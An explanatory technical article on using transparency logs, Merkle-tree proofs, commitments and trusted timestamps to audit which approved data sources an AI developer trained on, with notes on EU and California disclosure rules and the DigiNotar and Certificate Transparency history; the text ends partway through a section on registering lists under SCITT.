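# Transparency logs, cryptographic accumulators and trusted timestamps for auditing which sources an AI system was allowed to use

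## What an audit of allowed sources has to show

A language model is trained on licensed news archives, web crawls and datasets that other firms assemble, and once deployed it may query search engines, databases or other companies' models. An *upstream source* is any data or service outside the developer's control that feeds the system. A developer may draw up an *allowed list* of the upstream sources that a system may use, each in a stated version and for a stated purpose.

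Customers, regulators and copyright owners may want to know whether an AI developer kept to its list of allowed sources, but few of them can inspect the company. Engineers have faced a similar problem with website certificates and software updates, where users depend on the honesty of firms they cannot inspect. The tools from that work (append-only logs, cryptographic accumulators and trusted timestamps) can also support an audit of allowed sources, though each supports only part of a developer's claim that "we used approved sources".

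### A developer with 300 approved providers

Suppose a developer has approved 300 providers. Most supply training data. These include publishers, dataset vendors and a firm that resells crawled web pages. The others supply what the finished system uses while it runs, such as other companies' models and tool servers, which are programs the system can call to run a search or fetch a file. The developer finalizes version 1 of its list on 2 March 2026 and starts training on 16 March. On 1 September it adopts version 2, which drops one provider and adds two, making 301.

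In October, a publisher that appears on neither version notices that the released model can give many details of articles in its paywalled archive. The publisher suspects that the developer trained on the archive and asks whether it did. The developer answers that its system used only approved sources.

### Five claims in one answer

That answer runs together five claims, which different people make, record and check.

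| Claim | Who makes it | Who records it | Who can check it | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **List:** this was the allowed list, in this version and for this purpose | Developer | Log operator, from the developer's signed copy | Auditor who compares it with the list in the developer's own systems | Customers, regulators, the publisher |
| **Date:** the list was fixed by 2 March 2026 | Developer | Timestamp authority or log operator | Anyone with the list and the dated record | Regulators, courts |
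| **Membership:** source X is, or is not, on the list | Developer | Log operator, which holds a short value computed from the list | Anyone with the proof, including X | Source X |
| **Use:** the system used only listed sources | Developer | Developer, in its training and operating records | Auditor with access to the data and systems | The publisher, customers, regulators |
| **Rights:** the listed sources had the rights they claimed | Each provider | Provider and developer, in licences and contracts | Copyright owners | Developer, then its customers |

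One claim can be true while another is false. The developer could present version 2 as the list that governed the spring training run. If it had trained on data from one of the two providers it approved only in September, version 2 would hide the breach, and only a check on the date claim would expose it. Proof that version 1 does not include the publisher would not show what the developer trained on, because an engineer could still have copied in an unlisted folder. The publisher's archive may also have reached the developer through the firm that resells crawled pages. That firm is on the list, so the use claim would be true, but the reseller's claim that it had the right to sell the archive would be false.

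Mistakes about rights are common even when nobody intends to deceive. MIT Media Lab's *Data Provenance for AI*, an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets, found that widely used hosting sites had licence omission rates above 68% and error rates above 50%. A developer that copied licence details from those sites into its allowed list would copy the errors too, and cryptography would preserve them.

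The *Claimant Model*, from the documentation of the open-source transparency log software Trillian, is a useful way to sort out the parties. A claimant makes a claim, a believer takes some action that makes sense only if the claim is true, a verifier can find out whether it is true, and an arbiter acts on the verifier's reports of false claims. The claimant must sign a statement from which a reader can derive the claim without further context, and the claim must be falsifiable. A compound claim needs verifiers for every component. The developer's answer to the publisher is a compound claim. An auditor who can check a signature may know nothing about a licence, and the publisher knows exactly what it licensed but cannot see the training cluster.

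These are roles, and one organisation may fill several. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a 2026 standard from the IETF, the internet standards body, makes the same division under other names. An issuer signs statements, a transparency service registers them, and relying parties, including auditors, check the results. A developer that runs its own log is both issuer and transparency service, so an outsider should give the record less weight.

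The model case is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that tie a website's domain to a cryptographic key. It followed the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued such certificates, as Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) recount in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*. The claimant is the issuing company, the believer is the browser, and the verifier is the domain owner, which alone knows whether it requested the certificate. The log lets the owner find every certificate for its domain that browsers have accepted.

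The comparison is encouraging for the list claim but much less so for the use claim. The major browsers accept a certificate only after it has been logged, so the victim of a false certificate can find it in the log. But if a developer secretly uses an unlisted source, the log has no entry for it. A publisher searching the log for its own name would get the same empty result whether or not the developer was honest.

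### What model cards and data summaries leave open

Developers already publish descriptions of their data, most often in a model card, a short document that accompanies a model and describes its intended use, test results and some details of its training. Meiklejohn and colleagues observe that readers have to trust a model card because nothing prevents its publisher from lying, and that model cards are often vague about training data. *AIBoMGen* (2026), which presents a system for generating verifiable inventories of a model's components, also treats model cards as self-declared statements unless cryptographic verification or external oversight supports them.

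Legal duties to disclose have not produced the evidence an audit needs. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their training datasets. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the first responses in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. OpenAI lists "publicly available data, data that we partner with third parties to access", along with user-provided and synthetic data. Google acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material. Anthropic's response is the most detailed, but Shen and colleagues judge none of the three specific enough to guarantee the protection of copyright or personal data. OpenAI's sentence is also unfalsifiable, because it names no source or version and would be true whether or not the publisher's archive was in the training data.

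The European Union asks for more. In July 2025 the European Commission published a template for public summaries of training content, which it called a "common minimal baseline". The template covers public datasets, private datasets and scraped websites, but developers need to list only the top 10% of scraped domain names, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The trade publication PYMNTS reports that domains are ranked by the amount of data collected from them, and that small and medium-sized firms need to list only the top 5%. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summaries will help rightsholders obtain relevant information, and they may help large publishers. But if a publisher with a modest archive is missing from a summary, it can't tell from the summary whether the developer never scraped its site or the site fell below the cut-off.

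Shen and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that questioning the model would show the publisher whether its archive was used in training. A model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, so a failure to reproduce the archive does not show that it was left out. In other experiments they cite, models completed passages word for word although the passages were not in the training data, so a close match is not conclusive either. Shen and colleagues also distinguish between checking that the disclosed data really went into training and checking that the disclosure is complete. Checking completeness is much harder, because a tester has to know which documents to try. The publisher knows its own archive, but a regulator who wants to rule out every unlisted source has no such starting point.

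For copyright, the minimum useful disclosure on their account is a membership query, in which the owner submits a document and learns whether the training data contained it. Verifying the answer would still require access to the data. Developers have commercial reasons to refuse that access, and xAI has sued to block even AB 2013's summaries on the ground that they expose trade secrets. The remaining option is for a developer to commit to its list without publishing it, so that it cannot later claim a different one.

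### Hashes, signatures, commitments and Merkle trees

A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, gives 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. Even a slight change produces an unrelated hash, so the hashes of "Harbour Press Ltd" and "Harbour Press Limited" look nothing alike. Shen and colleagues regard this need for exact matches as a main drawback of cryptographic methods for training text, because a crawler may have stored an article with small changes. It matters less for a list of providers, because the developer can choose one spelling of each name in advance.

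A developer makes a *digital signature* on a file with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed exactly those bytes. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), the developer signs a statement of the dataset identifiers, versions and sampling policies used in training, and binds it to the hash of the finished model so that nobody can attach it to another model. The signature makes the statement hard to disown, but the statement can still be false, and the developer can still sign two different lists and show each to a different audience. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* describes a similar weakness in software updates, where a phone that relies only on the maker's signature gives no way to detect a thief who steals the key and sends a malicious update to one targeted user.

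A *commitment* is a short value that fixes some data, so that nobody can later change the data without detection. The developer takes its list L, draws a long random number r, and publishes

C = H(r ‖ L),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one string follows the other. Later it reveals r and L, and anyone can recompute C. As *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains, the hash function makes the commitment binding, meaning that the developer cannot open it to a different list, while the random number keeps the contents hidden.

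The random number matters for lists because, without it, someone can sometimes recover a list from its hash by guessing. Suppose someone has version 1 and a hash of version 2 made without a random number, with the names in alphabetical order. They know that one provider left and two joined, and can name 5,000 plausible newcomers. With 300 possible departures and 5,000 × 4,999 ÷ 2 possible pairs of newcomers, there are about 3.7 billion possible lists. An ordinary computer can hash them all within hours and find the one that matches.

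To reveal one entry without handing over all 300, the developer can use a *Merkle tree*. The developer hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one value remains. This value, the *root*, commits to every entry. To show that Harbour Press is on the list, the developer supplies an *inclusion proof*, which consists of that entry and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The checker uses these to recompute the root and compares the result with the published one. The proof needs about log₂ n hashes for n entries, so at most nine, or 288 bytes, for 300 providers.

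If the developer drops a provider or corrects a spelling, the root changes, but this exposes tampering only if somebody else holds the old root. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) points out that a company can later delete, edit or regenerate ordinary training logs without leaving a trace. The system it describes therefore places the root on a blockchain, outside the company's own files.

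### What logs, accumulators and timestamps contribute

A *transparency log* is a public or auditable record that only allows new entries to be added, with proofs that existing entries haven't changed. If the developer registers version 1 of its list in March, it cannot quietly substitute another list in October, because auditors can compare the list they are shown with the logged entry. Lavagnino (2026), in *What Makes a Log Transparent?*, describes such logs as a means of detecting problems. They don't prevent false statements from being entered, and a false statement stays in the log once it is there. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, similarly warn that a blockchain record of where training data came from does not prove that the record is true.

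An *accumulator* is a short commitment to a set. The developer can later use it to prove that a given source is in the set and, in some designs, that a source is not. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, its main security property is that nobody can produce a valid proof of membership for something outside the set, or of non-membership for something inside it. With a proof of non-membership, the publisher could therefore check that it is not in version 1 without receiving the other names, although the proofs in a plain accumulator may still leak something about them.

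A *trusted timestamp* is a signed statement by a timestamp authority that a given hash existed at a given time. With a timestamp from 2 March on the root of version 1, the developer can show that the list existed two weeks before training began, but not that it was the only list. A developer could obtain timestamps for ten different lists on the same day and later produce whichever suited it. If it had registered all ten under its name in a public log, the publisher could count them.

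## Writing a list of allowed sources that can be checked

A log or timestamp can show that a list has not changed, even if its entries are too vague to check. If version 1 contained the entry "licensed news content", nobody could prove that the entry included Harbour Press or excluded the publisher with the paywalled archive. Before computing any hash, the developer must decide what each entry stands for, how to identify it, and how to write it so that an outsider with the same facts produces the same bytes.

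### What counts as one source

The developer counts its sources by provider, which gives 300. It could use other units.

| Unit | Example of an entry | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Harbour Press Ltd | Which of its products the developer may use |
| Domain | Harbour Press's website | Which pages, and from what date |
| Dataset version | Harbour Press news archive, January 2026 release | Whether the developer's copy matches that release |
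| File | SHA-256 hash of one archive file | Who supplied the file, and on what terms |
| Model release | A named release of another company's model | What data that company trained it on |

Broad entries cover too much. "Harbour Press Ltd" would include the news archive that the developer's lawyers reviewed, but also any collection of reader comments that Harbour Press later sold to the developer. File hashes are too narrow, because if Harbour Press corrects one typo and sends the file again, the corrected file is an unlisted source. Inclusion proofs stay small even for a long list of hashes. A Merkle tree over 40 million files needs proofs of 26 hashes, or 832 bytes, compared with nine hashes for 300 providers. But somebody has to keep 40 million entries up to date, and an auditor has to make sense of them.

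For most training data, a workable compromise is to list each dataset version with the supplier's identifier and a hash of the files as delivered. Websites don't have versions, so their entries need a domain and the crawl dates. When another company hosts a model, the developer can't hash the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and has to rely on the release name that the company publishes.

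The European Commission's template for training summaries also works at the level of datasets. It defines a dataset as "a single, pre-packaged collection of data" and treats a filtered copy as the same dataset. California's training-data law may also apply to individual items. The law firm Goodwin (2025) infers from the law's wording that "data" and "datasets" cover any item used in training, including raw information.

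### Identifiers and encoding

A Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that accredited issuers assign to companies, identifies a company more reliably than its name, because firms merge, rebrand and share names. The owner of a dataset repository on a hosting site can replace the files without changing the repository's name, but the commit hash, which version-control software computes from the contents, identifies one particular version. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes snapshots of the web, labels each snapshot by year and week, as in CC-MAIN-2024-10.

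To check that it is absent from the list, a publisher must be able to work out the identifier it would have been listed under. If the developer can choose freely between a company name, a brand and a domain, proof that one of them is missing does little to show that the publisher is absent. The developer should publish a naming rule, such as "the company's Legal Entity Identifier, or its registered domain if it has none". It should also keep the identifier separate from the licence and dates, which the publisher could not guess.

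Even with agreed identifiers, two people can write the same list in different bytes. One program stores the É of "Éditions" as a single character, which takes two bytes, and another stores an E followed by a combining accent, which takes three. The two look identical on screen but produce unrelated hashes. Differences in spaces, line endings, date formats or the order of entries also change the hash. An auditor whose hash differs from the published one can't tell whether the cause is a stray space or a replaced provider, and a dishonest developer could blame any mismatch on formatting.

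The remedy is a *canonical encoding*, a set of rules that allows only one way to write given content. For JSON, a common text format for structured data, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785) removes spaces between items, sorts field names and fixes how to write numbers. It does not reorder the items in a list or reconcile the two forms of É, so the developer also needs a rule to sort the entries by identifier and another to convert all text to one Unicode form. The developer should publish all the rules with a short sample list and its correct hash, so that others can test their software.

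### Purpose, licence and dates

Each entry also has to state the conditions of approval. Harbour Press might let the system quote its articles in search results but not let the developer train on them, so an entry that doesn't state the permitted use would be ambiguous. An expiry date can be ambiguous too. "Valid until 30 April 2026" could mean that the developer must stop collecting data, may not start another training run, or has to halt a run still going in May. Separate dates for collection and use would settle this.

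The licence field should point to an exact text, using a standard label such as CC-BY-4.0 for a public licence or the hash of the signed contract for a private one. The developer should also record where it found the licence, because the records that are easiest to find are unreliable. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the audit behind the error rates that MIT Media Lab publishes. The audit traced 1,858 datasets in 44 collections used for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to follow instructions. For each dataset, annotators looked for a licence that its creators had given to the data itself, and compared it with the records on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code. The annotators cut the share of datasets without a licence from about 70% to 31% by checking the creators' own pages and papers.

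The records were too permissive for 29% of the datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. These shares overstate how often the records gave the wrong licence, because they count a blank entry as more permissive than a non-commercial licence. Even so, of 352 datasets whose authors allowed only non-commercial use, Hugging Face listed 113 under licences that permit commercial use. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistake the licence on a repository's code for a licence on its data. Their figures date from 2023 and cover fine-tuning datasets, so they can't be used to estimate error rates in contracts with news publishers.

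### Replacing one version with another

When the developer adopts version 2 on 1 September, it should reissue the whole list with a version number, a starting date and the hash of version 1, so that a reader can tell exactly which list version 2 replaced. The developer should put the dropped provider in a separate list of withdrawals, with the date and the reason, because the model it trained in the spring may still reflect that provider's data.

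Two versions can apply at once. Version 1 covers the spring training run, while version 2 covers the tool servers that the released system calls in October, so each training run and each deployment needs a record of the version that applied to it. The chain of hashes does not stop the developer from writing two rival successors to version 1, so the developer also has to register every version in a log.

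### Sources behind the listed sources

A well-formed list can still misdescribe what reaches the system. Suppose the developer's 300 entries include Harbour Press twice, once as Harbour Press Ltd and once under a trading name, Harbour Wire. If the developer later drops Harbour Press Ltd, the system may go on using the same articles under the Harbour Wire entry, and every membership proof will still be valid. Using one identifier per legal entity prevents this, but it won't catch two subsidiaries of the same group unless the entries also name the parent company.

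The firm that resells crawled pages is harder to deal with because the publisher cannot tell from the firm's entry whether the paywalled archive passed through it. The developer can ask the firm for a list of its suppliers in the same format, then include the hash of that list in the firm's entry. Resellers have commercial reasons to refuse, and if the firm does, the developer should write "suppliers unknown" in the entry.

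Real disclosures have similar gaps. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one crawler, the company's own GPTBot, but gives a collection period that begins around March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded. Presumably somebody else collected the oldest material, but OpenAI does not name them in its answers about crawling.

Datasets built from other datasets make the problem worse, because one entry can stand for hundreds of sources on different terms. In the audit by Mahari and colleagues, the Flan Collection contains 450 datasets and xP3x contains 467. The original sources are often lost after several rounds of repackaging. Volunteers scanned about 500 academic papers by hand to recover them, but "undisclosed web" still accounted for 7% of the results. Where a dataset had several licences, the annotators applied the strictest terms,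 which is a sensible rule for an allowed list too.

Synthetic text can bring in a source that nobody thought to list. If an approved vendor writes its practice questions with another company's model, that model is an upstream source and needs its own entry in the list. This was already common in 2023. OpenAI's terms of use, which bar customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, were the second most frequent terms in the audit, at 12.3%. Mahari and colleagues note a dispute over whether those terms bind a developer that did not itself generate the text.

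Current disclosures rarely let a reader trace synthetic text to its origin. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI names three of its own models and adds that it used "specialized internal and third-party models". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists only types of models, such as large language models and speech-to-text models, in the field for models on the market.

### Bill-of-materials formats

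The developer can write the list in an existing file format. A *software bill of materials* is an inventory of the components in a program, and its two main formats now also cover models and datasets.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, added AI and dataset profiles in version 3.0 (2024). A profile is a group of fields for one kind of component. The dataset profile has fields for the data's collection process, size and known biases. A "trained on" relationship links a model to a dataset and can include a start date, an end date and a flag for whether the information is complete. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, has covered machine-learning models and datasets since version 1.5 (2023). Each CycloneDX document can have a serial number and a version number, and can list outside services, such as tool servers, alongside datasets.

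A bill of materials records what went into a product. If the developer wrote the model's bill of materials and the list of allowed sources in the same format, an auditor could use a program to check that every dataset in the bill matches an entry on the list.

That check would only compare two of the developer's own statements. Validation software can confirm that a document has the required fields in the right form, but it would also pass an inventory that omits the publisher's archive. The completeness flag in SPDX is another unsupported claim. Both formats allow but do not require a hash of each dataset. An auditor with the files can recompute the hash, but a match does not show that the training program read those files and no others. Both formats also allow several valid ways to write the same inventory, so the developer still needs a canonical encoding.

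### What the law requires developers to name

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's AB 2013 requires a list this detailed. The EU rules come from the Commission's template. The California rules are in section 3111 of the state's Civil Code. The legal archive AGORA reproduces the amended text in *California AB-1170, SEC. 35* (2025).

| Kind of source | EU template | California |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for large ones, a general description of the rest | "Sources or owners", in a high-level summary |
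| Data licensed from rightsholders | Yes or no, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | As above, and whether the developer bought or licensed datasets |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description | As above |
| Scraped websites | Top 10% of domains by amount of content; for smaller firms, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower | No separate rule |
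| Synthetic data | Names of general-purpose models on the market, a description of others | Whether the developer used it |
| Sources used only while the system runs | Not required, unless the model learns from them | Not covered |

The EU's thresholds limit how much an outsider can learn. A public dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type used in training, so a developer never has to name more than 33 public text datasets. One very large dataset, such as Common Crawl, can push all the others below the threshold. The Commission requires little disclosure about licensed data because the rightsholders are parties to the contracts and already know about the use. This does not help the publisher in the example, which has no contract and wants to know what the developer used instead of signing one. If most of the 300 providers are licensed publishers, the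 developer could comply without naming most of them.

The Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain and used it for training. That would answer part of the publisher's question. The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works went into training.

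Under the template, each summary has a version number and links to earlier versions. A developer that trains a model further on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) reports that the EU's Digital Omnibus pushed back some of the AI Act's dates in July 2026. The AI Office still gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

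Compliance has been slow and incomplete. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found four summaries and one similar document, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By 7 August there were 39 summaries, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab found no developer that had named the websites it crawled, and most of those that used Common Crawl did not say which snapshot. It also had trouble working out which models some summaries covered.

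The template asks for domain names in the form "example.com", but the two summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic describe kinds of site instead. OpenAI's gives examples such as patent repositories and government resources, and Anthropic's adds that the sites include .com, .org and .net addresses. Common Crawl is the only public dataset that either company names. The 3% threshold might explain why other datasets are missing, but it can't explain why the domain names are missing.

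California's law has no size threshold, so it nominally covers small datasets that the EU template leaves out. It also requires developers to disclose when they first used the datasets, which the EU template does not. If a developer gave these dates for each dataset separately, a reader could spot one first used in March but approved only in September. However, the statute requires only a "high-level summary", and Shen and colleagues found the first responses too general for that comparison. The duty recurs with each new public release or substantial modification.

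### Letting users choose the sources

So far the developer decides which sources to allow. Some researchers want the system's users and the owners of the data to decide instead. OpenMined (2025) calls this *attribution-based control* in *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*. Under this approach, data owners keep enforceable control over how AI systems use their data in training and in operation, and users decide which sources the system draws on. For example, someone with a medical question could restrict the system to peer-reviewed journals.

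OpenMined, a privacy technology non-profit, argues that owners hold back most of the world's data because they face an all-or-nothing choice. Once they hand over a copy, an AI model can use it for any answer, including ones they would object to. More of them would share data if they could agree to some uses and refuse others.

Ordinary training makes it hard to control which sources a model uses, because it blends them all into shared weights. OpenMined compares this to addition, where nobody can tell from the total 7 alone whether it came from 1 and 6 or from 2 and 5. It proposes keeping widely shared knowledge, such as grammar, in the weights and putting facts specific to one source in separate stores that the model reads when it answers. An owner or a user could then switch off one store without retraining the model.

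The evidence for this is preliminary. OpenMined cites earlier models that looked up text in an outside database without losing performance, but it lists three assumptions that still need testing, including that a network can separate common knowledge from source-specific knowledge. Related methods have reduced accuracy on MNIST, a small benchmark of handwritten digits. Accuracy fell from 98.3% to 90% under differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any one example. It fell from 98.69% to 96.29% when developers trained separate models on unevenly divided data and averaged them. These results are weak evidence of how much accuracy a large language model would lose.

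A more modest proposal is to let buyers choose between finished models based on what went into them. A 2026 post on the blog Data Leverage argues for linked, verifiable records along the AI supply chain. For example, a doctor could attest that she wrote a textbook chapter and agreed to its use in training a health model. On an allowed list, Harbour Press would sign its own entry, so the developer would no longer be the only one vouching for it. This would catch invented licences and wrong dates. The post concedes that such records would raise costs, and its case depends on enough buyers, insurers or regulators caring about them.

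If the developer with 300 providers offers the setting, its users could block a listed tool server today, because the system calls that server while it runs. The Harbour Press archive would already be in the model's weights, so blocking it after training would require either a new model or the kind of separation that OpenMined has yet to demonstrate.

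## Recording the list in an append-only log

After writing version 1 in a canonical encoding, the developer needs to record the list somewhere that it cannot later edit. The best-tested method is an append-only log, which engineers adopted for website certificates after a breach in which a company's own records proved useless.

### The DigiNotar breach and Certificate Transparency

DigiNotar was a Dutch *certificate authority*, a company that issues website certificates. In 2011 an intruder took over all eight of its certificate servers. *Black Tulip* (2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report on the breach for the Dutch government, dates the first false certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar noticed the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew of, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the damage. But it had missed a certificate for Google's domains. Somebody used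 that certificate for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran. The certificate was discovered only when its contents appeared online on 28 August.

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out others. DigiNotar had kept its log files on the servers that the intruder controlled, and the investigators found signs of tampering. Suspicious entries were therefore weak evidence of what the intruder had done, and a lack of them was no evidence that nothing had happened. Some servers also held serial numbers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's official records. Because nobody could tell which certificates were genuine, industry standards required DigiNotar to revoke every certificate from the affected authorities.

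Certificate Transparency records certificates in public logs run by several independent operators, rather than leaving the record to the issuing company. Anyone can submit a certificate to the logs, and anyone can read them. As Laurie, Messeri and Stradling explain in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the logs neither prevent nor detect false certificates. Domain owners have to look for false certificates in the logs and then get them revoked by ordinary means. Likewise, the operator of a log that records lists of allowed sources would not check whether the developer respects its list.

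### How the log's tree works

A transparency log is a Merkle tree over all the entries that its users have submitted. It is separate from the developer's own tree, which covers its 300 providers. The developer signs a statement containing the root of its own tree and submits the statement to the log, where it becomes one entry among those from many other companies.

The specification by Laurie and colleagues, known as RFC 9162, uses one formula for the leaves at the bottom of the tree and another for the nodes above them:

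leaf hash = H(0x00 ‖ entry)

node hash = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values zero and one, and "left" and "right" are the two hashes directly below the node. Without the prefixes, leaves and nodes would use the same formula. Two neighbouring leaf hashes, joined together, make a string of 64 bytes, and the node above them would be the hash of that string. The string would therefore also count as an entry with that hash, and anyone could produce an inclusion proof for it even though nobody had submitted it. The prefixes prevent this because the input for a leaf never starts with the same byte as the input for a node. Cryptographers call this property *second preimage resistance*, which means that, given one input, nobody can find a different one with the same hash.

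Suppose the log has eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, and the developer's statement about version 1 is entry 5. In the diagram, L5 is the leaf hash of entry 5, and N4–7 is the node above entries 4 to 7.

```
                    root
              /              \
         N0–3                  N4–7
        /    \                /    \
    N0–1      N2–3        N4–5      N6–7
    /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
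  L0    L1  L2    L3    L4    L5  L6    L7
```

The inclusion proof for entry 5 has three hashes: L4, N6–7 and N0–3. The publisher with the paywalled archive can check it as follows:

1. Hash the developer's statement to get L5.
2. Combine L4 and L5 to get N4–5.
3. Combine N4–5 and N6–7 to get N4–7.
4. Combine N0–3 and N4–7, and compare the result with the log's root.

The entry's number determines the order of the two hashes in each step. In binary, 5 is 101. Reading from the right, a 1 means the supplied hash goes on the left, and a 0 means it goes on the right.

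A consistency proof lets someone check that the log's earlier entries are unchanged. Suppose a regulator saved the root, N0–3, when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The proof is a single hash, N4–7. The regulator computes H(0x01 ‖ N0–3 ‖ N4–7) and compares it with the new root. If the operator had altered or removed entry 2, or inserted another entry before it, the two values would differ.

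The proof is longer when the old size is not a power of two. If the publisher saved the root when the log had six entries, just after the developer's statement was added, the publisher needs the three hashes N0–3, N4–5 and N6–7. It uses the first two to rebuild the old root and all three to rebuild the new one. If both match, the larger log contains the smaller one unchanged.

Both kinds of proof grow slowly as the log gets longer. In a log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, an inclusion proof has 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and a consistency proof has at most 21. To show that Harbour Press is on version 1 and that version 1 is in the log, the developer needs nine hashes from its own tree and 20 from the log's, or 928 bytes in all.

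### Log states and monitors

All these checks compare a result with a root, so the publisher needs a root that the operator can't later deny having issued. At regular intervals the operator signs a *log state* (called a "signed tree head" in Certificate Transparency), which contains the root, the number of entries and the time. If the operator rewrites the log, someone who kept an earlier signed state can use it to prove the change.

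In Certificate Transparency, the operator first returns a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay, which each log sets for itself. According to Laurie and colleagues, a false certificate can be in use for up to twice that period before anyone can find it, so a 24-hour delay could mean two days. The developer in the example has two weeks between finalizing its list and starting to train, which should be ample time to replace the promise with an inclusion proof.

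A *monitor*, which can be a person or a program, then has to read the log. It downloads every entry, recomputes the root and checks it against the signed state. Whenever the state changes, it repeats the check and looks through the new entries for anything of interest. It has to read all of them because there is no short way to prove that an entry is absent from an ordinary log. The next section discusses this problem.

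A monitor working for the publisher would collect every statement under the developer's name. Two different statements describing version 1 would be a warning sign, as would a version 2 whose hash of the previous list doesn't match version 1. The monitor could spot both problems even if the statements contained only hashes. The developer should also monitor the log, because a statement it didn't make would mean somebody else was using its signing key.

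Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes a failure to check public logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS resolver. Millions of devices use this resolver to translate website names into network addresses. Fina said it had created the certificates for internal testing. All twelve were in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, from outsiders.

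Cloudflare runs some of those logs and a monitoring service for its customers. It gives three reasons for the failure. Its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to a numerical address. Cloudflare also manages too many names for its staff to review every alert by hand, and it had not built adequate filters. Finally, it had not switched on alerts for all of its own domains because they were so noisy. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it called the detection lucky. Most DNS software, unlike browsers, accepts certificates that are not in any log, so Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs. *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* explains that Cloudflare has since changed its alerts to skip the certificates that it manages.

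Noise is less likely to be a problem for allowed lists, since a developer might issue only a few versions a year. Finding someone to monitor the logs is a harder problem. A large publisher could run its own monitor, but a small one would probably depend on a trade association or a regulator.

### Split views, gossip and witnesses

A dishonest operator can pass all of these checks by keeping two trees and showing them to different parties, which is called a *split view* or equivocation. Suppose the operator colludes with the developer. It could show the publisher a tree in which entry 5 is the original version 1, and show a regulator a tree in which entry 5 is a doctored version 1 that already includes the two providers approved in September. Both would receive valid inclusion and consistency proofs, because each proof is checked only against roots its recipient has seen. The risk is greatest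 when the developer runs the log itself.

Laurie and colleagues conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party until there is a way to compare what different users see. One way is *gossip*, in which users exchange the signed states they have received. If two states have the same number of entries but different roots, the operator's signatures prove that it was dishonest. RFC 9162 leaves gossip undefined and calls it an active area of research. The publisher and the regulator could manage a crude version by email, but they would have to know of each other and remember to do it.

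*Witnesses* make the comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last log state it signed. When the operator presents a new state, the witness asks for a consistency proof, checks it and adds its own signature. This takes little work because the witness doesn't have to read the entries. Readers then accept a state only if enough witnesses have signed it.

The number of witness signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Suppose readers require signatures from 5 of 7 named witnesses. Two conflicting states would need ten signatures between them, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. In general, if readers require m signatures from n witnesses, a split view can succeed only if at least 2m − n witnesses sign both states. A threshold of 3 out of 7 would give no protection, because the operator could show one state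 to three honest witnesses and another to three others.

A developer can also register its list in several logs. Cloudflare notes that many browsers similarly accept a certificate only with proof of submission to at least two logs, which makes it harder for a certificate authority and a log operator to collude. But using more logs also makes it easier to hide a rival list. If the developer put one version 1 in the first log and a different version 1 in the second, a monitor that watched only one of them would miss the conflict. The developer should therefore name its logs in advance, and readers should reject any list that is not in all of them.

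### Registering the list under SCITT

Certificate Transparency logs accept only certificates. RFC 9943, the IETF supply-chain standard, defines an architecture called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), whose format accepts any kind of statement, although it was written for software. In SCITT, the log's operator is called a transparency service.

The developer first makes a *signed statement*, which has a payload and a header. The payload here would be version 1 of the list. The header names the issuer, which would be the developer, and the subject, which might be "allowed sources for system A". Version 2 should carry the same issuer and subject so that readers can find every version. If the list is confidential, the payload can be a commitment to it instead.

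The transparency service then registers the statement in five steps:

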